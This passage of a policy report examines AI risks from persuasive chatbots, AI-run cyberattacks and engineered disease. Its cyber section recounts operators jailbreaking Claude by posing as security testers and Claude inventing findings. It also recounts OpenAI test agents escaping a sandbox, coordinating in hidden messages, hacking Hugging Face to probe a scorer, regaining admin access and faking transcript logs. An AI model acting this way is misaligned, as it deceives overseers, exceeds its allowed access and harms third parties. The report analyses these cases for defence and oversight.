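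Evidence for a loss of common ground is also mixed. *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt* argues that ranking content to hold each person's attention splits a shared culture into filter bubbles, where people see mostly what they already believe. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, but their own study found that X's algorithm demotes posts by traditional media. People can therefore lose a common source of news without being cut off from opposing views.

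### AI that writes its own arguments

A language model can write a new argument for each reader, whereas a recommender system can only choose among existing posts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people.

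In the main task, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers told the persuasive AI to supply a lot of information, which earlier work had identified as the best strategy.

Some of the human persuaders had won their places through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The best could win £1,000.

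| Persuader | Number of people | Shift beyond the control group | Unrestricted AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | none | about 9.7 points | 4.2 points |

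The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The results can therefore be explained without any exceptional insight into human psychology. They are still worrying, because AI can easily produce long replies quickly.

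In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

These results are mixed evidence for Chapman's scenario. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. People who change sides that easily are not locked into hostile camps. But whoever runs the most persuasive system could change many people's minds at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with better AI might beat rivals that have a stronger case.

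The setting probably makes the AI look more persuasive than it would be in practice. Participants had agreed to have a conversation, and they gave their second rating as soon as it ended. On a social network, most people would ignore a stranger who sent them 294 words about housing policy. An influence campaign would first have to get their attention, and any change of opinion would then have to last until they voted.

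Coordinated AI accounts could help with both. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations, and note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. At the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £7, so a million conversations would cost £7 million. Software removes most of that expense, as well as the need to find enough skilled people.

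A network of accounts could also make a fringe opinion look popular by agreeing with one another. Experiments in which one person talks to one AI don't test this kind of influence. The recommender system would also use the accounts' likes and replies in its estimates, so it might promote posts that hardly any human had liked. Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, raised the broader possibility of generative AI augmenting recommender systems when it interviewed Ivan Vendrov, who has written about aligning such systems.

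### From changed opinions to failed institutions

A small change in opinion about immigration is much less serious than a government that can't explain its own decisions. The experiments provide almost no evidence about the last two steps of Chapman's scenario, partly because researchers change one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. Both groups still vote in the same elections, hear politicians who have learned to write for the algorithm, and read newspapers that depend on it. If the algorithm harms both groups equally through those channels, the experiment won't detect the harm.

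Chapman's account also doesn't show how hardened conflict would lead to decisions that nobody can explain. Bitterly opposed politicians can usually give reasons for what they do. They might hand decisions to an AI system because they can't agree, or follow whatever the feed promotes until their policies become inconsistent. Both are possible, but neither follows from polarisation alone. Officials in a country with calm politics could equally adopt AI to save money.

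*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) describes the rule of law, universities and a free press as the backbone of democratic life. It argues that these institutions are strong because they can adapt while people still accept their knowledge and actions as legitimate, and that this works through relationships between people. If nobody can give the reason for a court's ruling, a lawyer has nothing to challenge and a later judge has nothing to correct. The public already finds many government decisions hard to follow, but it would be a much bigger change if ministers and judges couldn't follow them either.

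The whole sequence is also less likely than it sounds as a story, because each step is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that feeds have a 20% chance of seriously hardening political conflict, that this has a 20% chance of leading to institutional failure, and that such failure has a 20% chance of leading to a moderate catastrophe. The chance of all three is 0.8%. That would still deserve attention if millions of lives were at stake, but it is far from Chapman's view that the process is already well under way.

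### Would people adapt?

Some of Chapman's readers think he makes people seem too passive. On MetaFilter, one commenter agreed that there are many reasons to be sceptical of AI but objected to Chapman's "overly-online view of human behavior" and thought he badly underestimates how adaptable people are. Another complained that he counts corporate behaviour, web advertising and various social ills as AI. Such a broad definition makes it difficult to say what AI itself has caused.

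These comments are anonymous, but the experiments give them some support. Half of the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study had X open for less than about 20 minutes a day, even though the researchers had selected people with political posts in their feeds. Sentinel's interview with Vendrov describes the evidence on polarisation and echo chambers as unclear. The blog post *Signal Boost* (2025) presents a study under the heading that the algorithm probably isn't at fault and the problem is us. If people would be hostile to each other under any ranking, changing the algorithm will achieve less than Chapman hopes.

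Even if societies eventually adapt, they can go through a moderate catastrophe first, since that is by definition one from which humanity recovers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes how eighteenth-century advances in printing spread new ideas quickly and played an important role in both the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Europe did learn to live with cheap print, but more than two decades of war followed the Revolution. Printing was only one cause among many.

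Adaptation can also make things worse, as when the councillor adapts to her feed by learning to write angry posts. The outcome depends on whether voters learn to discount such posts faster than politicians learn to write them, and none of the experiments measured that.

Chapman's argument is therefore stronger if he claims that feeds and persuasive AI could worsen a conflict that has other causes. The evidence that a recommender system could lead to collapse largely by itself is weak.

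### Where to intervene

**What the system maximises.** The best evidence is for changing what the ranking rewards. Piccardi and colleagues made people slightly warmer towards the other party by demoting hostile posts, with no significant change in time spent on X or how often people posted. This doesn't prove that the company would lose nothing by making the change. The rate of favouriting posts was 4.15% with fewer hostile posts and 4.96% in the control group. With 727 participants, that difference can't be distinguished from chance, but if real, it would matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

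Somebody would also have to decide which posts count as antidemocratic, and a government could abuse that power. Bridging-based ranking partly avoids the problem by promoting posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Signal Boost* recommends it as a way to reverse polarisation. Simply showing people more from the other side is less reliable, since Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which this reduced polarisation and another in which polarisation increased.

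**Choice of ranking.** X already let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, and 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the algorithmic default. Switching it off didn't reverse its apparent influence, because people still followed the accounts they had added while using it. A chronological feed would probably do more good as the default for new users, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, but lets them keep a profiled feed as the default.

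**Personal data.** Chapman wants to end digital surveillance because he thinks databases of personal information are a main resource for harmful AI. With less data about each user, a recommender system would be less able to identify what provokes them. The nearest test is switching users to a chronological feed, which needs only a list of the accounts they follow, and the results were disappointing. Limits on data would probably do even less against persuasive chatbots if their main advantage is the amount of information they supply, since they can supply it without personal data about the user.

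**Proof of origin.** A publisher or camera maker can attach a cryptographic signature to a file, so that readers can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. This could expose a forged video or a fake newspaper article. It would do little about hostile posts from real politicians, and it doesn't show whether a claim is true. Signatures would also have limited effect if ranking algorithms didn't use them. X's algorithm, for example, was demoting traditional media even though readers could easily see who had published the posts. None of these experiments tested whether signatures change what people believe.

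**Limits on automated accounts.** Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the speed and length of its messages were capped. A platform could impose similar caps on accounts that send political messages. But an operator could open thousands of slow accounts, each as persuasive as a coached debater, so the platform would also need to limit how many accounts one person can have. Checking passports would enforce that limit but would greatly reduce privacy, especially for dissidents. *Signal Boost* suggests zero-knowledge IDs, which use cryptography to let people prove facts about themselves, such as that they are a real person, without revealing who they are. People could still rent their verified accounts to an operator, so platforms would have to keep looking for accounts that act together.

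## Cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their authority

Forecasters most often expected major harm to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Unlike recommender systems, these could do their damage within hours. A person can direct an AI system to break into a computer network, or an AI agent can break in without being told to because doing so helps it finish a task. The network's owner has to deal with stolen passwords either way, and may not know at first which has happened.

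So far, victims of these intrusions have lost data, money and time, but none of the intrusions has come close to a moderate catastrophe. Much larger damage would depend more on which systems the AI reached and how quickly people could restore them than on the AI itself.

### Attackers who use AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude for espionage and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, but confirms only a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking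 it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. They also divided the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work, for example, so the operators had to check its results.

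Outsiders have had little chance to verify this account. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic published no technical traces for other investigators to look for, and that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore Anthropic's estimate, based on what it could see of its own product.

A second case left much more evidence. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the attacker's conversations with Claude on the open internet. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit found that the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer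 records. Claude objected at first, pointing out that people doing authorised security tests don't need to hide their actions. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks.

Some of Gambit's claims should be treated with caution. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million records must include something besides living residents, such as companies, dead people or duplicates. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that it had been hacked. Gambit also published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, when it had reason to want attention. Sources also differ on the number of victims. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives nine agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise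 of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 government organisations and a water utility.

Dragos, an industrial security company, nevertheless confirms the most important part of the story. It helped Gambit investigate the attack on the Monterrey area's water utility and analysed more than 350 files from it, mostly AI-written programs. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that Claude did most of the technical work and that OpenAI's models processed the stolen information. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the attacker's prohibited requests. Both accounts could be true if the models refused obvious requests for help with hacking but answered ones that looked like ordinary data analysis.

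The attacker had apparently not planned to target the water supply. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the industrial side, identified it without prompting as a possible route to the control systems, and tried to log in but failed. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems by any other route. Dragos doesn't think current models give attackers new ways to manipulate industrial equipment. The models do help attackers find that equipment sooner, and WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* warns that utilities will have less time between a break-in and a possible disruption.

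This way of working has since spread from spies to ordinary criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which state services, extortion gangs and individuals ran attacks through AI agents. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuild it whenever it was detected. In another case, a criminal broke into one software supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. These cases show that a small group can now run operations that used to need many skilled people, but not how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being unusual.

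### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test of OpenAI's models. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. But the models could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to get out of the sandbox.

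They had a reason to look for one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack, a research prototype it never meant to release, to be highly persistent. During training, the model had also received rewards when it got results through unauthorised shortcuts.

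OpenAI had several chances to notice this behaviour:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking for someone to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and began adding their own.
- By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
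- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server knocked it out. Responders found the next day that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, closed some of the routes they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings during this period and failed to act on others.

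On 8 July OpenAI started new experiments with tens of thousands of agents, and some found another way to leave messages for one another. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous AI behaviour, examined what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work by giving others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

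OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found a slightly different motive, which was mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they assumed it would also check their logs and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did recognise that the attack was outside their task, but they carried on.

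The agents got into Hugging Face's systems by using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and flaws in the systems themselves. On 11 July an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, agents had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took internal passwords and private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attacker altered the public models and datasets that other developers download.

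Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Its AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals, and the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about the break-in. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and it found Hugging Face credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it already had. This was on 20 July, twelve days after agents in the July tests had first reached the internet. Meanwhile, agents from a different unreleased model had found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

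The outside investigation was valuable but limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that the agents under investigation had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately used. The two findings may concern different logs, but if they concern the same ones, OpenAI's monitoring is less trustworthy than the company believes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search their training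 data.

OpenAI also argues that its products are much safer than its test set-up. In early experiments, giving the model the instructions and tools from its products made it more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. But companies run very large numbers of agents. If each of the 700 attackers had been 100 times less likely to take part, about seven would still have done so, and they could have shared what they found with the others.

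### From stolen data to failed infrastructure

The NotPetya cyberattack did not involve AI, but it shows how a software problem can grow. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable, through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread through the networks of multinational companies and damaged businesses around the world, including some in Russia. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

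In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for about five days.

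NotPetya's damage was roughly ten times California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, but at least twenty times below the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A simple formula helps show what would close that gap:

total loss = organisations affected × loss per day × days to recover

As an invented example, suppose an attack halts work at 10,000 large organisations and each loses $1 million a day. The total loss would be $30 billion if they all recovered in three days, but $300 billion if they needed thirty, which is enough to reach OpenAI's threshold.

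An attack or faulty update can harm more organisations when they share the same software. NotPetya reached its first victims through a program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and CrowdStrike's customers received the same bad update at almost the same time. Harm could also have spread through Hugging Face, because developers in many companies download models from it. OpenAI's agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a modification, but nobody merged it into the company's software. If the agents had instead altered a popular public model and Hugging Face had failed to notice, people who downloaded it could have become victims too.

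When infrastructure systems depend on each other, an outage does more harm each day, and the daily harm grows as the outage continues. In the week-long blackout described at the start, for example, hospitals might not run short of diesel until the sixth day. Repair crews need phones to coordinate, and phone masts need electricity. An outage can therefore start killing people long after the attack has ended, and two weeks without power could do much more than twice the harm of one.

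Slow manual recovery prolongs the disruption, especially if the attacker destroys something. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but reinstalling every computer takes days or weeks, and replacing destroyed transformers takes longer.

Most of the recent attackers had good reasons to avoid widespread destruction. Spies want to stay hidden, and extortionists need a victim who can still pay. But a government at war may want its enemy's power grid to fail, and such an attack can spread well beyond its target, as NotPetya did. Wartime sabotage therefore seems the most likely way for an AI-run cyberattack to become a moderate catastrophe. AI would help saboteurs attack many utilities at once, which used to require a large team that understood each utility's equipment.

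An agent with an ordinary task could cause a blackout by accident. On 4 July OpenAI's agents disabled the package server by using it too much. Similar carelessness inside a grid operator's control network could cut off a city's power. The Hugging Face attack faded when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once. An agent that manages a utility's network day after day might not stop by itself. At present, such accidents are more likely to cause local outages than a continental one, because few operators let agents run their equipment. That could change as agents get cheaper and more reliable.

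### Whether defenders gain as much

AI systems have quickly become much better at hacking. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The models that attacked Hugging Face were probably well beyond that level. In OpenAI's tests, 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had each been solved by at least one model.

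Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic says that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source programs. A software company has advantages over an attacker because it has the complete source code, it can search for flaws before it releases a product, and a single update can protect every customer who installs it. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, defenders might eventually find most of them.

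AI also helps defenders investigate intrusions. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. But the commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI had turned off the relevant safeguards for the agents under investigation as part of its test.

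The main objection is that finding a flaw is much quicker than removing it everywhere. A browser can update itself overnight, but a water utility may have to wait for scheduled maintenance before it can change the software that runs its pumps, and some of its equipment may no longer receive updates. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then look for organisations that haven't installed it. AI lets them do this faster, which makes the weeks after a fix is released more dangerous for organisations that are slow to install it.

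Defenders as a whole may well gain as much as attackers over several years. But the gains will probably go first to large technology companies, which have plenty of engineers and can update their products quickly. Hospitals and small utilities, where a cyberattack is most likely to kill people, will be exposed for longer. The balance could therefore shift towards defenders on average while the risk of a moderate catastrophe rises.

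### How to stop an intrusion from becoming a catastrophe

Before releasing a powerful model widely, its developer can give software companies and infrastructure operators private access, so that they can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. The head start has to be long enough for companies to write the fixes and for organisations to install them. Three months would help browser users a great deal, but do little for a utility that updates its control systems once a year. A rival may also cut the head start short by releasing a comparable model. Security teams also need a way to prove who they are, so that a model's safeguards don't block them while they are responding to an attack.

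Better software would help against both human attackers and wayward agents. The attacker in Mexico exploited at least 20 known or newly found weaknesses, and Dragos attributes intrusions like this one mainly to familiar problems, such as weak passwords and exposed systems. Manufacturers can spare customers from having to solve these problems themselves, for instance by shipping equipment without default passwords and making login credentials expire quickly. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a single public dataset would have been useless if they had already expired. Companies can also send an update to a small group of customers first, which would have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage. Urgent security fixes are harder to release gradually, because every hour of delay leaves the remaining customers vulnerable.

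Separate networks can limit the damage if an attacker gets in. Someone who breaks into a water utility's billing system should have no route from there to its pumps. In Monterrey, a login page kept the attacker out of the gateway to the industrial network, but a single password is weak protection against a system that can try thousands of guesses. Complete separation is difficult because managers want live data from the plant and suppliers want to maintain equipment remotely. OpenAI's sandbox had the same weakness. It blocked direct internet access but left one shared server connected, and the agents found it. Dragos therefore recommends that utilities also watch for unusual activity inside their control networks.

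Manual operation limits the harm when everything else has failed. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. A utility that has automated its substations and dismissed those workers would take much longer. Offline copies of important data serve the same purpose. Greenberg reported that Maersk recovered a crucial part of its network only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one office before NotPetya arrived. Spare equipment and regular practice cost money every year and may never be needed, so private operators will tend to spend less on both than society would want. This is the strongest case here for public funding or a legal requirement. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments invest in societies' resilience to cyberattacks and set rules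 on testing and incident disclosure for the companies that build frontier models.

AI developers can do the most about agents that break out of tests. OpenAI is adding several independent barriers to its test environments, on the assumption that agents may defeat any one of them. It is also using AI more widely to read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Such monitoring would probably have helped in July, when the agents discussed their plans openly. It may work less well if future models learn to hide their intentions or alter more of their own records.

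Better monitoring helps only if people act on the alerts, and on 27 June they saw an alert and let the test continue. A company could set a firm rule in advance that any unauthorised contact between agents, or any attempt to leave the sandbox, stops the whole experiment until someone outside the research team approves a restart. This would interrupt many harmless tests, so researchers under pressure to finish would want exceptions. The rule should cover training as well as testing, since the agents began leaving notes for one another during training.

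Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Developers also have to change what they reward, so that an agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible scores better than one that breaks the rules to complete it. However, a model might then give up on difficult tasks that it could have solved, and developers often don't know which tasks are impossible. They could sensibly start with OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks.

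## Engineered disease and war

Epidemics and wars kill people directly, while cyberattacks mostly kill indirectly, for example by cutting off a hospital's power. An epidemic or a war could kill millions of people within a few years. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. Engineered disease and war are the clearest ways for AI to contribute to harm of that size soon, because people can already cause both without its help, and AI would only have to make them easier or more likely.

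AI might help a small group engineer a disease that previously only a government programme could have made. It would contribute to war differently, because governments already have more than enough weapons for a terrible one. The danger is that AI leads them to use those weapons hastily or by mistake.

### From intention to outbreak

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to get through several stages, and can fail at any of them. This is a simplified version:

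| Stage | How AI might help | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | explaining and organising published research | safeguards on AI models, police work |
| Obtaining materials | limited help | checks on DNA orders and customers |
| Laboratory work | troubleshooting failed experiments | lack of skill, colleagues who notice |
| Release | limited help | police and intelligence work |
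| Spread | none needed | early detection, protective equipment, cleaner air, vaccines |

The last stage largely determines the death toll. An agent that doesn't pass between people harms only those the attacker exposes to it, while a contagious one can spread worldwide from a single city.

Past attackers have often failed at the earlier stages. Biosecurity experts interviewed by The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons caused no known casualties. The experts worry that AI could help a similar group succeed.

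According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen. The more immediate danger, according to the article, is that AI makes planning, troubleshooting and coordination easier for people who already mean harm.

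Experts disagree about how close that danger is. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he expects a sudden jump in AI's biological abilities, and possibly a bioweapon incident that affects a whole society, within a year. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the risk, according to Enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. The summary also reports greater concern about specialised models that learn directly from DNA and can propose sequences not found in nature.

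Such models already work to some extent. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes research from Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI helped design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people. But a fairly small model can do this kind of design, so someone could build such a model without the computing power of a company like OpenAI.

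### A trial with beginners

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

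Half of the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The participants received no training beyond laboratory safety and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

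The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and nine successes are too few to show much about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

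Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance. They devised this analysis after the trial, when the planned comparison had turned out to be weak, so it deserves less confidence. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

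One explanation for the small benefit is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing experiments and can't easily get from text. But the models also often gave wrong advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviewed the participants' conversations with them. The paper also reports that the accuracy of such advice has risen since mid-2025, which makes the trial less reassuring about current models.

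Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is weak protection because some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. But almost no one completed the central sequence, so a beginner would still need much more than basic skills to make a virus this way.

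Developers' own reports on newer models are more alarming. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with a safety report, called a system card, which states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. However, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

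Anthropic's assessment is compatible with the trial's results. The trial tested beginners, who may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, but a well-resourced attacker could employ biologists who would. Mythos 5 is also about a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and the results don't rule out a substantial benefit even from the older models.

The system card doesn't prove what people could do in a laboratory, though, because Anthropic is assessing its own product and, as Hong and colleagues warn, high scores on tests of biological knowledge may overstate how much a model helps with physical experiments. No comparable trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have been published. One would be worth its cost if it were large enough to detect a doubling in the success rate.

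### Stopping an engineered outbreak

RAND, an American research organisation, argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, RAND recommends combining restricted access to models, checks on materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on protection and new medicines, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

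AI developers can act earliest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind automatically block suspicious requests, monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, and limit some advanced abilities to vetted users. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to weaponise pathogens. Enikos.gr reports that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad. A government laboratory has other ways to get scientific help, so blocking its account may only slow it down.

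These filters also hinder useful work. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make a vaccine. Vetting gives medical researchers access, but the company has to tell a real researcher from an impostor. These safeguards don't cover a model that an attacker can download and run privately, or a specialised biology model whose maker has none.

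Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model an attacker used. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter asking for stricter controls. By late 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire. Biosecurity experts praised the rules, but with reservations.

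American rules don't bind suppliers in other countries, so buyers could go elsewhere unless other governments adopt similar rules. AI-designed sequences are also a problem because they may not closely resemble anything on a list of known dangers. The company Radical Numerics says its model identifies both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, but the claim needs independent testing before anyone relies on it.

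If prevention fails, authorities need to notice the outbreak quickly. Infected people shed traces of many pathogens into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill enough to see a doctor. If infections double every four days, a warning 20 days earlier would come when there were 32 times fewer of them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national wastewater programme since 2020. The EU's revised wastewater directive, in force since January 2025, also provides for health monitoring, but member states have until mid-2027 to write it into national law. Most routine tests target known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar one, but it costs more.

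Protective equipment and cleaner air don't require anyone to know what the pathogen is, as long as it spreads through the air. Their effects multiply:

new infections per case = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each case of a disease would infect three people without protection (R₀ = 3), and that respirators and cleaner air each prevent 40% of infections. With no protection, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of spread. One measure reduces that to about 360, and both together reduce it to about two. Neither measure has to be perfect, which is a good reason to invest in both.

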